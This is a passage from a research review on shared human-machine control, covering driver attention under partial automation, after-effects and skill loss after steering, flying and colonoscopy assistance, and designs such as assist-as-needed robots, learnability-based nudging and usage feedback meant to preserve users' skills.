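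A larger study gives Abbink's view some support, but it is based on what people said they would do. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) describes an online survey of 1,260 people who regularly used partial automation. Ford's and Nissan's systems have cooperative steering, so they stay on when the driver adjusts the car's position in its lane, whereas General Motors' and Tesla's stop centring the car. Participants watched videos filmed from the driver's seat and said whether they would steer to one side of the lane and whether they would hold the wheel.

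In one video, the car passed a pickup whose trailer was touching the lane line. Owners of cooperative systems were 40% less likely than other owners to say they would drive past it hands-free. When the pickup had been weaving, they were 48% less likely. On a clear road, the two groups gave similar answers about driving hands-free. The lead researcher, Mueller, suggests that people may be reluctant to steer if doing so means they have to keep reactivating the system.

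Most owners believed that their system allowed cooperative steering, whether or not it did. If the design influenced their answers, it probably did so through habit rather than knowledge of the design. But the comparison is also between brands, and people who buy a Ford or a Nissan may differ from people who buy a Tesla. Owners of cooperative systems were also 36% more likely to say they would steer to one side on the clear road, where there was nothing to avoid, so they may simply like steering more.

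Everyone in the Tesla and Volvo field trials had received training, and both manufacturers told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, but many did not. None of these studies randomly assigned people to cooperative or non-cooperative steering and filmed them for a month, which would be a much better test of Abbink's argument.

### Whether less attention has meant more crashes

Crash records for older cars show neither a clear benefit from partial automation nor the clear rise in crashes that might follow if drivers pay less attention when using it. IIHS (2024) describes two analyses of BMW and Nissan cars, one using insurance claims and the other using police reports from 17 states. In the insurance data, partial automation did not significantly reduce claims beyond the reduction from features such as automatic emergency braking.

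In police reports, Nissan Rogues with partial automation had fewer front-to-rear crashes than those without it, but IIHS's researcher concluded that something other than the automation was probably responsible. Rogues with partial automation had 62% fewer of these crashes than cars with no crash-avoidance features, compared with 54% fewer for Rogues that had only emergency braking, collision warnings and adaptive cruise control. The apparent benefit of partial automation was just as large on slower roads, where drivers seldom use it. The benefit was greatest in the dark, and the Rogues with partial automation were more likely to have good headlights.

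Neither set of records shows whether the system was on at the time of a crash, so any harm or benefit is mixed in with the miles people drove without it. The older *Naturalistic study of level 2 driving automation functions*, from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, did record which features were active. It found no statistical link between the use of these features and crashes or near-crashes, but it had only 5 minor crashes and 66 near-crashes to analyse.

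The most recent national figures also don't show whether drivers pay less attention over time. US road deaths fell by 6.7% in 2025 to an estimated 36,640, according to Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026), but many things affect that number. IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026) reports growing benefits from combinations of features in Mazda cars, such as emergency braking and lane departure prevention. These features mostly act when something is about to go wrong and leave the driver in control the rest of the time, so they give drivers less reason to stop watching the road.

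Lower attention need not lead to more crashes if the car handles enough hazards by itself. Suppose a crash happens only when both the car and the driver miss a hazard. If the car misses a share m of hazards, and the driver misses a share d with assistance on and d₀ without it, assistance reduces crashes when:

m × d < d₀

In the last two weeks of the Volvo trial, group C was distracted for 33.7% of the time with Pilot Assist and 18.7% without assistance. If drivers miss hazards in proportion to the time they are distracted, the car would have to handle at least 45% of hazards on its own to make up for the extra distraction. A good system might manage that, but the 45% figure also depends on the car's failures being unrelated to the driver's. If drivers relax because the car handles ordinary traffic well, they may be looking away when it meets an unusual hazard it can't handle.

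*Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode*, by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes two crashes in 2024 in which Ford Mustang Mach-Es using the BlueCruise system hit stationary vehicles at highway speed, one in San Antonio and the other in Philadelphia. CBT News reported that three people died and that neither driver tried to brake. The NTSB concluded in March 2026 that the San Antonio driver was distracted, probably by the navigation system, because of overreliance on the automation. The Philadelphia driver was impaired by alcohol, speeding and probably using a phone. Collision Repair Mag reports that the NTSB identified overreliance as a factor in that crash too.

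Ford's BlueCruise has cooperative steering and also monitors drivers' attention. After investigating two crashes, the NTSB found that the monitoring did not effectively prevent distraction. Two crashes are too few to show how often this happens or how many crashes BlueCruise has prevented. The board also recommended requiring cars to record crash data, which could help researchers find out whether partial automation was on.

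## What users can still do when assistance is withdrawn

The field studies of drivers recorded what people did while assistance was on. To find out how assistance has changed people's abilities, researchers have to switch it off, and if people then perform poorly, there can be several causes.

A user who misses the bottle on the first attempt without assistance may be showing an after-effect, may never have learned to do the task alone, or may have lost a skill they once had. Any of these could produce the same size of error. Researchers can identify an after-effect by letting people continue without help, since the error soon shrinks. To detect failure to learn, they need a comparison group that practised unaided for the same time. To demonstrate skill loss, they need a record of what the same people could do earlier and a way to rule out other reasons for the decline. Few studies collect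 all the evidence needed to distinguish the three.

### Steering after the help stops

Miller (2018), in *Behavioral Adaptations of Drivers to Autonomous Systems*, looked for after-effects of active lane keeping. At the University of Washington, 48 people each made eight simulator drives of about 20 minutes, spread over three days. For 30 of them, a system controlled the car's position in its lane during drives 3 to 6. The other 18 steered for themselves throughout. During drives 2 to 7, everyone also did touchscreen tasks, such as finding a contact or changing the temperature.

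Miller measured how much the car weaved within its lane. Because the touchscreen tasks made steering harder, the fairest comparisons are between drives 7 and 2, with the tasks, and between drives 8 and 1, without them. The figures below are calculated from the coefficients of Miller's statistical model.

| Group | Weaving in drive 7, compared with drive 2 | Weaving in drive 8, compared with drive 1 |
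|---|---|---|
| Assisted in drives 3 to 6 | 16% more | 4% more |
| Never assisted | 9% less | 13% less |

On their first drive without the system, the assisted drivers weaved more than they had before using it. Lack of practice could explain why they hadn't improved, but not why they had got worse. By the next drive, drive 8, they were almost back to their starting level, as one would expect of an after-effect. But drive 8 was also easier, so the problem may have remained for drivers who were doing something else at the same time.

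In drive 8 the assisted group still lagged behind the others, who had improved with 80 more minutes of steering practice. The gap was only just statistically significant, and it looks more like a mild failure to learn than an after-effect.

Some habits also outlasted the assistance. In drive 2, 22% of the assisted drivers' glances at the touchscreen lasted more than two seconds. In drive 7, 36% did, while the other group's share stayed at 19%. The assisted drivers also left less time to avoid hitting the car in front, although the system had never controlled their distance from it. The drivers could presumably still look up and drop back, so these are changes in attention and strategy. Miller compared glances only in drives 2 and 7, so the study can't show how long the habit of taking longer glances persisted.

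The drivers knew before they set off whether the system would be on. The three researchers who debated shared steering had together tested a sudden failure in a simulator experiment at Delft, published in 2015. Thirty-two people drove a single-lane road at a fixed 100 km/h, for about seven minutes in each of five conditions. In one condition they steered unaided. In two, a motor continuously turned the wheel towards the centre of the lane, at normal strength in one and double strength in the other. In the last two, the motor acted only when the car was about to stray more than half a metre from the centre. In one of these, it stopped as soon as the car was heading back within that limit, while in the other it kept guiding the car until it was nearly central.

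Near the end of each drive, the experimenters switched off the guidance without warning, 1.5 seconds before a bend. They compared the car's maximum distance from the centre of the lane in that bend with its maximum in a similar bend earlier in the drive.

| Guidance | Earlier bend, guidance on | Bend after switch-off |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 m | 0.46 m |
| Outside the band only | 0.42 m | 0.46 m |
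| Outside the band, then back to the centre | 0.37 m | 0.48 m |
| Continuous | 0.34 m | 0.56 m |
| Continuous, double strength | 0.27 m | 0.68 m |

When the double-strength guidance stopped, drivers strayed significantly further from the centre than after no guidance or guidance only outside the band, although it had kept them closest to the centre while it was on. Normal continuous guidance followed the same pattern, but its after-effect was not significant. The band systems probably avoided an after-effect because their drivers were already steering alone most of the time. With the simpler band system, the car was outside the band for less than 3% of the drive, and most drivers didn't notice that the system had stopped.

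Drivers seem to have made more than one kind of error after the guidance switched off. Those who had been resisting the continuous guidance tended to stray towards the inside of the bend over the next three seconds, with correlations of 0.58 at normal strength and 0.54 at double strength. They resemble the treadmill walkers who kept pressing down after the robot had stopped pushing up. Other drivers had almost let go of the wheel under the double-strength guidance, so they had to start steering again just as the bend began.

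The researchers found that drivers recovered quickly. Still, sudden failure of strong guidance left drivers briefly less safe than if they had been steering all along. After the double-strength guidance failed, they came within 3.7 seconds of crossing a lane line on average, compared with 5.2 seconds for unguided drivers in the same bend. The researchers argued that after-effects were less dangerous than driving without continuous guidance, in which drivers came within 2.4 seconds on average. But that figure is the closest call in more than six minutes of driving, while the 3.7 seconds is the closest call in only 14 seconds, so unguided drivers had far longer to make a mistake.

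### Pilots who once flew by hand

After a few minutes of guidance, drivers can show an after-effect but can hardly have lost the skill of steering. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) used a Boeing 747-400 simulator to test 16 airline pilots with years of exposure to automation. The pilots had flown almost 18,000 hours on average, nearly three-quarters of that time in aircraft with a computer that navigates along a programmed route. All had once trained to fly without such aids, but only two said they still sometimes practised with everything switched off.

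The pilots' hand-flying was rusty but mostly intact. During the arrival and the approach to the runway, they did not stray significantly more often from their assigned course, height and speed when flying by hand than when using the autopilot. They had more trouble after abandoning a landing, when a pilot has to climb away and do several things quickly. In one of the two hand-flown conditions, they missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds by more than 10 knots.

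The pilots did much worse at keeping track of the flight. Without the navigation computer, 15 of the 16 could still tune a radio beacon and fly to it. But seven were off by at least two nautical miles in judging where they had to abandon the landing, six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended below the minimum height. Only one pilot completed the exercise without an error of this kind. The pilots made these errors when they had to consult the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next.

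The pilots also had difficulty diagnosing faults. When the experimenters made all the airspeed readings false, every pilot commented that something was wrong, yet 15 followed the readings until the aircraft warned of a stall. Half triggered at least four such warnings. Pilots who said they sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings did no better, perhaps because they had rehearsed only a few familiar faults.

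Casner and colleagues interpret these problems as skill loss, but they tested each pilot only once, with no earlier scores for the same pilots and no comparison group that flew less automated aircraft. Some pilots may never have been good at diagnosing unfamiliar faults. The pilots also worked without the advice a copilot would normally give.

An older experiment that Casner and colleagues describe makes the interpretation more plausible. In 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained people to fly by instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. Their hand-eye skills had lasted well, but their memory for procedures and their ability to keep track of a flight had declined. Unlike the airline study, this experiment also measured the pilots' skills before the break. But its pilots had stopped flying, whereas airline pilots still watch the automation and could in principle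 keep their skills by following what it does.

The experimenters asked the airline pilots every two minutes or so what they were thinking about. Those whose thoughts wandered from the flight more often made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. Casner and colleagues suggest that these pilots had got out of the habit of following the flight when the computer was navigating, and had lost the skill as a result. A simpler explanation is that people make more mistakes when they aren't concentrating, whatever their skill. The correlation doesn't show whether the errors came from a habit built up over years or a lapse during the test.

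### Colonoscopy before and after AI

In a US survey reported by Scientific American, 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills to AI. Some of the most direct evidence on this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor steers a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software marks suspicious areas on the screen, but the doctor moves the camera and decides what to remove, so the two don't share control.

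*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such software at the end of 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors were experts who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

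Before the doctors started using AI, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, on days without AI, they found at least one in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%). The drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be due to chance alone. They found about as many advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per examination as before.

This is an observational study, and other things changed when the software arrived. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 before AI to 1,382 afterwards, with and without AI. The later patients may therefore have had fewer adenomas to find. Their median age was three years lower, and adenomas are much more common in older people. Budzyń and colleagues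 still found a decline after adjusting for age, but they only separated patients under 60 from the rest. The later group also included more men, who have more adenomas, so that difference does not help explain the decline.

Detection rates fell most at the two centres where they had been highest at the start. The researchers acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually good result to be followed by a more ordinary one. They also had no data on how long the doctors spent examining the bowel. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that this could make a large difference to what the doctors found, and adds that it is unclear whether the later patients examined without AI were chosen at random.

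The results from the days with AI are also hard to interpret. In a separate randomised trial, the same software had raised detection by about 20% in relative terms. If nothing else had changed, a similar effect would have raised the Polish rate from 28.4% to about 34%. Instead, doctors using AI found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, fewer than before they had the software. Their own ability may have fallen, with the AI making up for part of the loss. But detection would also have fallen on days with and without AI if the later patients had fewer adenomas. The study didn't include a comparison with similar centres that never introduced AI, which would have helped to settle this.

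Even if the software caused the decline, the doctors may not have lost an ability. They switched between days with AI and days without it, so many had probably used it shortly before the examinations that showed the decline. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that reliance on AI made them less motivated and less focused when they had to decide alone. A doctor who has got used to waiting for a marker on the screen might search as carefully as before after a week without one. The change would then be closer to an after-effect than to skill loss, but nobody tested whether it faded.

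A longer study found no decline in detection without AI over three years. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) followed a single centre in Japan that installed detection software in half its examination rooms. The analysis covered 4,712 patients, half of them examined without the software. Doctors who had already been good at finding adenomas even improved at finding them without AI, whereas in Poland the centres with the best initial rates had declined most. The Japanese study is also observational, and its one centre may have had unusually careful doctors. But it ran much longer, so a general loss of skill from regular use of AI should have had time to appear.

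### Help that replaces practice

Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, studied people who were still learning a skill, unlike the expert doctors and pilots, who already had one. They asked 124 adults to solve logic puzzles in which five clues fixed the order of six objects. Each solved puzzle earned one point, and points were worth money. Everyone worked alone for about 8 minutes, then for 20 minutes under one of three conditions, then alone again. During the middle period, one group had no help. The other two could ask a simulated AI to reveal the correct position of an object as often as they liked, but lost part of a point each time.

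| Help available | People | Gain in correct objects per minute | Time per puzzle in the final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42 | 1.95 | 92 s |
| AI at 0.18 points a request | 39 | 1.66 | 87 s |
| AI at 0.1 points a request | 43 | 1.32 | 112 s |

People with the cheapest help improved least, but the evidence that they improved less than the group without AI is weak (one-sided p < 0.10). All three groups were equally accurate in the final test. The clearest difference was in speed, as the group with the cheapest help took about 20 seconds longer per puzzle than the group without AI. People with more expensive help were no slower than the group without AI, so merely having AI available did not slow them down.

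These comparisons probably understate the effect of heavy use, because 33 of the 82 people who could ask for help never did. Those who asked finished with a lower score than those who didn't, at 3.42 correct objects per minute against 3.86. But they had chosen to ask, perhaps because they found the puzzles harder, so this gap is weak evidence of how the help affected them.

Wu and colleagues also measured how long people worked on each puzzle before asking for help. Those who spent a larger share of their time working alone improved more, even after adjusting for initial ability. The number of requests was unrelated to improvement. The estimated benefit of working alone was small and barely distinguishable from zero. Because people again chose how long to persist, the result is consistent with effort building skill but doesn't prove it.

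All three groups improved, so the experiment measured only a mild failure to learn. The final test began soon after the help ended, so some of the slowness may have come from readjusting to working without it. A test a week later could have separated readjustment from failure to learn.

Programmers may face the same problem. Wu and colleagues cite a randomised study by Shen and Tamkin at the AI company Anthropic, in which programmers learned to use an unfamiliar library (a collection of ready-made code). AI assistance could weaken their grasp of the concepts and their ability to read and debug code, but some ways of using the AI kept them thinking and preserved their learning. This too is evidence of failure to learn, since the programmers hadn't known the library beforehand.

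### From advice to a joystick

The studies of doctors, puzzle solvers and programmers are relevant to shared control in some respects. For one, assisted performance can be a poor guide to what someone can do alone. When Wu and colleagues predicted people's final scores from their performance in the middle period, the predictions were too high for those who had used AI and too low for those who hadn't. Performance under blended control can mislead in the same way.

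The result on independent effort may also carry over. People who ask for a clue before struggling with a puzzle miss out on practice, as do stroke patients who "ride" a robot, letting it move them. Two people using a robot arm at the same α could likewise get very different amounts of practice, depending on how much of the steering they attempt themselves.

But advice leaves the movement to the person. The Polish doctors steered the camera on every examination, with or without AI, so their results can't show whether people lose manual skill when a machine does part of the moving. Doctors can also ignore a marker on the screen without any effort, whereas at α = 0.8 a user who disagrees with the machine has to push several times as hard. And because advice exerts no force, its users can't develop the kind of after-effect seen in the Delft drivers, who kept resisting a motor after it had stopped.

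Airline pilots are a better guide here because their automation did take over the movement, though by traded control. If their experience is typical, steering skill would decline less than researchers have found detection and reasoning to decline. Operating a robot arm takes both kinds of skill. The user has to move the joystick accurately, but also plan a route around the other bottle, remember which directions the joystick currently controls and notice when the arm is heading for the wrong object. The pilots' results suggest that a user would get worse at planning and noticing sooner than at moving the joystick.

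That prediction applies only to people who could already steer well when they first got help. The pilots had practised hand-flying thoroughly before they came to depend on automation. Someone whose wheelchair-mounted arm has assisted them from the start has not had that practice, and is more likely never to have learned to steer well unaided. Disabled users' unassisted control can also change because their condition does. If a person with a progressive illness steers worse after a year with an assisted arm, anyone who compares the result with their earlier score would wrongly attribute some or all of the decline to the arm.

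### The experiment nobody has run

No study described here gave different groups different assistance strengths for a long period, then tested them without assistance weeks after it ended. Researchers would need such a study to learn how assistance strength (α) affects lasting skill.

| Study | What it measures | Strengths compared | When people worked unassisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller | After-effect, with some failure to learn | On or off | In the two drives after assistance |
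| Delft steering experiment | After-effect | Normal and double | Within seconds |
| Casner and colleagues | Skill loss, inferred without a baseline | None | Once, during a career with automation |
| Budzyń and colleagues | Possible skill loss | None | Between days with AI, for three months |
| *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* | Possible skill loss | None | In rooms without AI, over three years |
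| Wu and colleagues | Failure to learn | Two prices for the same help | Soon after assistance |

The Delft experiment varied the strength of the help, and stronger help left a larger error, but only for seconds. Experiments with robot arms have varied α over a wider range within a single session. The colonoscopy studies lasted much longer, but their doctors kept using AI throughout and all had the same kind of help.

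Results from the short experiments can't simply be extended to long use. The error-driven model predicts that a user who spends months at α = 0.8 will keep less skill than one at 0.5, and will regain most of the lost skill within a few rounds of practice. The Delft result agrees with the first prediction only in direction, and it concerns drivers who still knew how to steer. On the second prediction, neither the pilots nor the Polish doctors were retested after a period of unassisted practice, so we don't know how quickly they would have recovered.

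## Whether assistance can help now and still build skill

In the error-driven model of skill, more help means less learning, because users can't learn from errors that the machine has removed. But α, which sets the amount of help, is constant in that model, and designers can vary it over time, between situations, or between parts of a task.

Suppose the assistance starts at α = 0.8 and falls by 30% after every round of practice. With the same rates of learning and forgetting as before, a beginner reaches a skill of 0.81 after ten rounds, compared with 0.85 for someone who practises without help and 0.38 for someone whose help stays at 0.8. The beginner's largest error is 0.50, while the person practising without help starts with an error of 1. However, their errors over the ten rounds add up to similar totals, 3.4 and 3.8 respectively. If people learn only from errors, gradually reducing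 the help prevents the largest errors but not most of the others. Preventing the largest errors is still very useful when they would cause a fall or a crash.

### Help that fades unless errors sustain it

Rehabilitation therapists try to give patients the least help that will get them through a movement. Engineers call the robotic version assist-as-needed control. Emken and colleagues, who ran the treadmill experiments, derived a rule for it by having the robot minimise a cost on every step:

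cost = ½ × (error in step height)² + ½ × λ × (robot's force)²

Here λ is the price of help. The rule that minimises the cost is, in simplified form:

R(next) = r·R − s·e, where r = f / (1 + λK²)

R is the robot's force, e is the error on the last step, and s sets how strongly the robot reacts to that error. As before, f is the share of their own force that walkers keep from one step to the next, 0.76 on average. K is the stiffness of the leg. Any positive penalty on help makes r smaller than f. With the values that Emken and colleagues used (λ = 0.1 and K = 3 newtons per centimetre), r is 0.40, so after a step without error the robot drops 60% of its force, while the walker drops only 24%.

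The robot has to relax faster than the walker because both are correcting the same error. Each adds force when the error is large and relaxes when it is small, so the slower one to relax ends up doing most of the correcting. If both react equally strongly, each settles at a force proportional to 1 / (1 − share of force kept). A robot that keeps 40% of its force then does 29% of the correcting, and one that keeps 90% does 71%. This is why the robot took over from the four walkers when Emken and colleagues set it to keep 90%. The full rule also has a term for the push itself, which builds up too if the robot relaxes slowly.

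With the faster setting, ten healthy walkers made much smaller errors when the push began than without help. But the help never faded completely, because the robot kept reacting to the ordinary variation in their steps. Emken and colleagues then made it largely ignore errors within three standard deviations of each walker's usual step height, or about 4 centimetres on average. The help then faded to nothing for all ten. The walkers' after-effects, which show how much they had learned to counter the push themselves, did not differ significantly from those after unaided practice.

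The early help therefore did not clearly reduce what the walkers learned, although ten people are too few to rule out a small reduction. Emken and colleagues warn that this approach may slow learning, since people meet the full difficulty only gradually. They suggest that exaggerating errors may work better than reducing them when large errors do no harm.

Some evidence also comes from patients. Marchal-Crespo and Reinkensmeyer describe a robot that stroke patients had allowed to lift their arms. When designers added a forgetting term to the robot, the patients put in more effort, and their movements became only slightly less accurate. Without such a term, a robot holds its help constant once the errors stop, and the patient faces no further challenge. *Model Predictive Control-Based Assist-as-Needed Strategy for Reducing Motor Slacking in Robot-Assisted Rehabilitation* presents a newer controller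 meant to address the same problem.

### Overriding only the costly mistakes

Assist-as-needed control responds to how well someone has been doing. A machine could instead evaluate each action as the person makes it and step in only when the action would significantly hurt performance. Bragg and Brunskill (2020) proposed such a rule, Stochastic Q Bumpers, in *Fake It Till You Make It*. They aimed for what they call learning-compatible performance support, which is help that also lets people learn a task or maintain a skill.

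Under this rule, the machine compares the learner's action with the best available one by estimating the total reward the task can still yield after each, if everything goes well afterwards. If the difference is below a threshold, the learner's action goes ahead. Above the threshold, the machine may substitute its own action, and it is more likely to do so as the difference grows. With a threshold of 10 points, for example, a slightly clumsy movement that loses 4 points always goes ahead. One that loses 30 might go ahead seven times in ten, and one that loses 60 only four times in ten.

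Learners therefore see the results of all their small mistakes and some of their large ones. This rule leaves most commands alone, whereas blending alters every command a little, so a good result is more often the learner's own doing. However, the machine must be able to calculate how bad the result of every possible action would be. According to Srivastava and colleagues, the method also assumes that learners improve as a particular kind of learning program does, by updating estimates of how much reward each action brings.

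Srivastava and colleagues compared Bragg and Brunskill's rule with their own system, Proximal State Nudging (PSN), on the simulated spacecraft landings. After 300 attempts, simulated learners trained with PSN landed significantly better alone than those trained with the rule, and did about as well with help. Srivastava and colleagues did not make this comparison with people, because the rule needs a trained expert program and the driving tasks they gave human participants were too complex for them to train one.

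### Guiding learners to where help makes a difference

PSN takes its main idea from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who held that people learn best in the "zone of proximal development", between what they can do alone and what they can do with help. Srivastava and colleagues turn this zone into a number for every situation, or state, that a learner might be in:

learnability = expected reward with help − expected reward alone

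The system rescales the result to between 0 and 1. It then reduces the assistance where learnability is high:

α in this state = usual α × (1 − learnability)

The example below uses invented numbers to show how this would work for a novice on a racetrack. The rewards already run from 0 to 1, and the usual α is 0.8.

| State | Reward with help | Reward alone | Learnability | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
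| On a straight | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.76 |
| Entering a tight bend | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Already spinning off | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.76 |

The driver learns little on the straight, which is too easy, or in the spin, which is too hard. In the bend, the driver's share of the command rises from 20% to 60%.

PSN also steers the driver towards states with high learnability. It looks a short way ahead, compares several possible paths, and gives each one a score:

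score = 0.5 × average learnability along the path + 0.5 × task reward

Suppose the ideal line through the bend has an average learnability of 0.2 and a reward of 0.9, which gives a score of 0.55. A wider line is slower, so its reward is only 0.7, but its average learnability is 0.6 because novices struggle to recover from it. It scores 0.65, so PSN guides the driver along the wider line. If the wider line were likely to end in a crash, its reward might fall to 0.3. Its score would then drop to 0.45, and PSN would choose the ideal line.

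This measure of learnability shows where help improves someone's performance, which isn't always where practice would. A person with a tremor may lift a cup much better with help but still be no better at lifting it alone after months of practice. PSN would rate lifting the cup as highly learnable and reduce the help where the person needs it most.

### Two driving experiments

Srivastava and colleagues tested PSN in a driving simulator on 60 people, mostly university students. Half drove laps of a racetrack and half practised parallel parking. For each task, ten practised with PSN, ten with ordinary blending at α = 0.8, and ten without assistance. Everyone drove unassisted before and after practice.

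The racing drivers had only two practice laps. Lap times then improved about five times as much in the PSN group as in the blending group. The PSN group also improved more in smoothness and in how closely they followed an expert's line, but these differences were not significant. Compared with people who had practised alone, the PSN group improved significantly more on those two measures but significantly less in lap time. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that people practising alone concentrated on lap time and neglected other parts of good driving. But everyone had been told to minimise lap time, and it improved most after practice without help. People practising alone also had more than twice as many collisions during practice as either assisted group.

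In the parking experiment, people had four practice attempts. The PSN group's times and collisions improved more than those of either other group, but the strong statistical evidence came mainly from tests that began at an unfamiliar angle. In those tests, the PSN group's gain was up to seven times the blending group's, though such a ratio can look large if the comparison group hardly improved. During practice, the PSN group had less than 60% as many collisions as people practising alone, but ordinary blending was significantly safer than PSN. Blending may have been safer because PSN treated all the approaches to the parking space as equally good for the task and chose between them only by how learnable they were.

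The tests came right after practice, in sessions of about an hour, so they can't show whether the gains lasted. Srivastava and colleagues present PSN as a way to reduce "skill atrophy", but their participants were learners, so the experiments address failure to learn. They don't show whether PSN would prevent skill loss in someone who already drives well.

Experts might get little practice with PSN at first. Someone who does almost as well alone as with help has low learnability everywhere, so α stays close to its usual value. As their skill declines, the gap between their performance alone and with help widens, and PSN returns some control if it keeps updating its estimates. If learnability is set to the error that help at α = 0.8 would remove, an expert's skill in the error-driven model would fall from 0.86 to 0.70 and stay there, compared with a fall to 0.55 under constant help at α =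 0.8.

### Nudging or weaker help

The same calculation makes it hard to credit the nudging for the user's final skill. When skill settles at 0.70, α has fallen to 0.61. A constant α of 0.61, with no estimate of learnability and no steering towards useful states, would have produced the same skill.

In the driving experiments, the comparison group used blending with a constant α of 0.8. If PSN reduced α as its general method prescribes, its drivers had more control than the blending group and may have learned more for that reason alone. The guidance hypothesis would also predict that people learn poorly from constant help like the blending group's.

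People who practised alone didn't improve most on every measure, as they should have if less help always meant more learning. This suggests that weaker help isn't the whole explanation, though a moderate amount of help could still be better than either a lot or none. The racing groups also differed in the expert driving they followed, since PSN chose among five expert laps while ordinary blending used a single expert's demonstration.

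Two further groups would help settle the matter. One would receive the same α as PSN drivers in each state, but without steering towards learnable states. The other would receive that steering at a constant α of 0.8.

The experiments also don't test how well PSN adapts to individuals. Srivastava and colleagues estimated learnability beforehand from other novices and kept the estimates fixed. On the racetrack, the estimates depended on position and speed, so two drivers taking the same bend at the same speed would get the same guidance, whatever each had already learned.

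### Handing over one control at a time

An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers divided the task by control instead of by situation. In *Shared Autonomy for Proximal Teaching*, novices drove the racetrack both alone and with help at α = 0.8. The software identified which control the help had made the most difference to, whether steering, brake or accelerator. The novices then practised for five minutes with full command of that control, while the software kept 80% of the command over the other two.

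To check the software's choices, the researchers hired a professional racing coach to watch videos of 20 drivers and say what each should work on first. For the ten who had driven with strong help, the software's choices matched the coach's more than 90% of the time. The software was significantly less accurate when it used only the laps people drove alone.

Another 30 people then either had this coaching or spent the five minutes practising alone. The table shows how their unassisted driving changed.

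| Measure | Practised alone | Coached |
|---|---|---|
| Lap time | 11 s faster | 29 s faster |
| Times the car crossed a lane line or left the track | 3.4 fewer | 33.5 fewer |
| Jerkiness | 2.1 higher | 6.6 lower |

All three differences between the groups were statistically significant. The lap-time result is the opposite of the one in the PSN experiment, where people who practised alone gained most. The two studies used the same track but different amounts of practice and different kinds of help, and neither study explains why the results differ.

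The coached drivers also received spoken guidance on which control to practise. That guidance might have produced part of the gain even without the machine's help. No group practised a control chosen at random, so the comparison also can't show how much the software's choice of control mattered.

Drivers found this kind of help significantly more challenging than ordinary strong assistance, but rated the two about equally helpful. One driver who had practised steering did not feel "better when doing it" but noticed an improvement in the test laps. If such experiences are common, users who set their own level of assistance may avoid the help that teaches them most.

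### Learning to work with the machine

For some people, the skill worth building is using the assistance itself. *CANINE* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot guide dog that coaches its user in getting through a doorway. The software divides the task into walking to the door, opening it and entering the room. It estimates the user's ability at each part from how long they take, then has them practise the weakest. A camera on the user's chest records each attempt. A language model then identifies what went wrong and gives spoken advice, such as to stand closer before reaching for the handle.

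Twenty sighted people tried the task blindfolded, half of them with this coaching and half with general instructions. Coached users became 8.6 seconds faster at opening the door, compared with 4.5 seconds for the others, and 7.0 seconds faster at entering the room, compared with 2.3. There was no significant difference in walking to the door, which mostly meant following the robot. The coached group also practised the parts separately while the others repeated the whole route, so some of the benefit may have come from more attempts at the hard parts.

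Five of the coached users returned two weeks later. They had become faster still at opening the door and slightly slower at the other two parts. Delayed tests like this are rare, but nobody from the comparison group came back, and five people are too few to show how well such skills usually last. Yu and colleagues also coached one blind man, aged 70, who cut his time for opening the door from 22.4 seconds to 9.1. He wanted cues he could feel as well as hear, and the ability to pause or skip the advice.

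These results show that a robot can help someone get through a door and also teach them to do it better with the robot, so help and learning need not conflict when the goal is to do the task with assistance. The results don't measure what people can do without the robot.

### Showing people how much help they take

The systems described so far decide how much help to give. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) left that decision to the user and tested two ways of influencing it. In the study, 704 people practised fraction arithmetic, most of them with an AI assistant that gave hints freely but revealed a full answer only on request. Everyone then took a test without the assistant.

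After each practice problem, some participants received feedback that described how they had used the assistant, explained what that meant for their practice, and suggested something to notice about their understanding. The feedback didn't tell them to ask for less help. Others earned 10 points for a correct answer reached alone or with hints, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the full answer. Another group received both feedback and points.

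With feedback, people asked for the full answer on about 12% of problems and got about 65% of the test right, compared with 16% and 60% without it. Both effects narrowly passed the one-sided tests that Maier and colleagues had planned in advance. Estimates of the change in the odds of a correct test answer ranged from a 2% fall to a 133% rise. The points had no significant effect on either outcome. They reduced use of the assistant overall, not requests for full answers in particular.

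The feedback worked mainly by making people less likely to request full answers on consecutive problems. About as many people asked for at least one full answer with feedback as without it. But after asking once, 56% of those with feedback asked again on the next problem, compared with 70% of those without.

The feedback had little harm to prevent, because people who had the assistant without feedback or points scored 62% on the test, not significantly below the 65% of those who had practised without AI. People who had the assistant with feedback but no points scored 67%. The test came immediately after practice, so it is unclear whether this small benefit lasted.

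A robot arm could give similar feedback, since its software already records both the user's commands and its own. It could show how much of the steering the user did that day and which movements the machine mostly made. But users would also need an easy way to act on this information. Someone asking an assistant for answers can stop asking, but a blending system helps with every movement until the user changes the setting. When Collier and colleagues gave people a dial to change it, most didn't adjust it after starting the task.

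## When shaping a user's habits counts as manipulation

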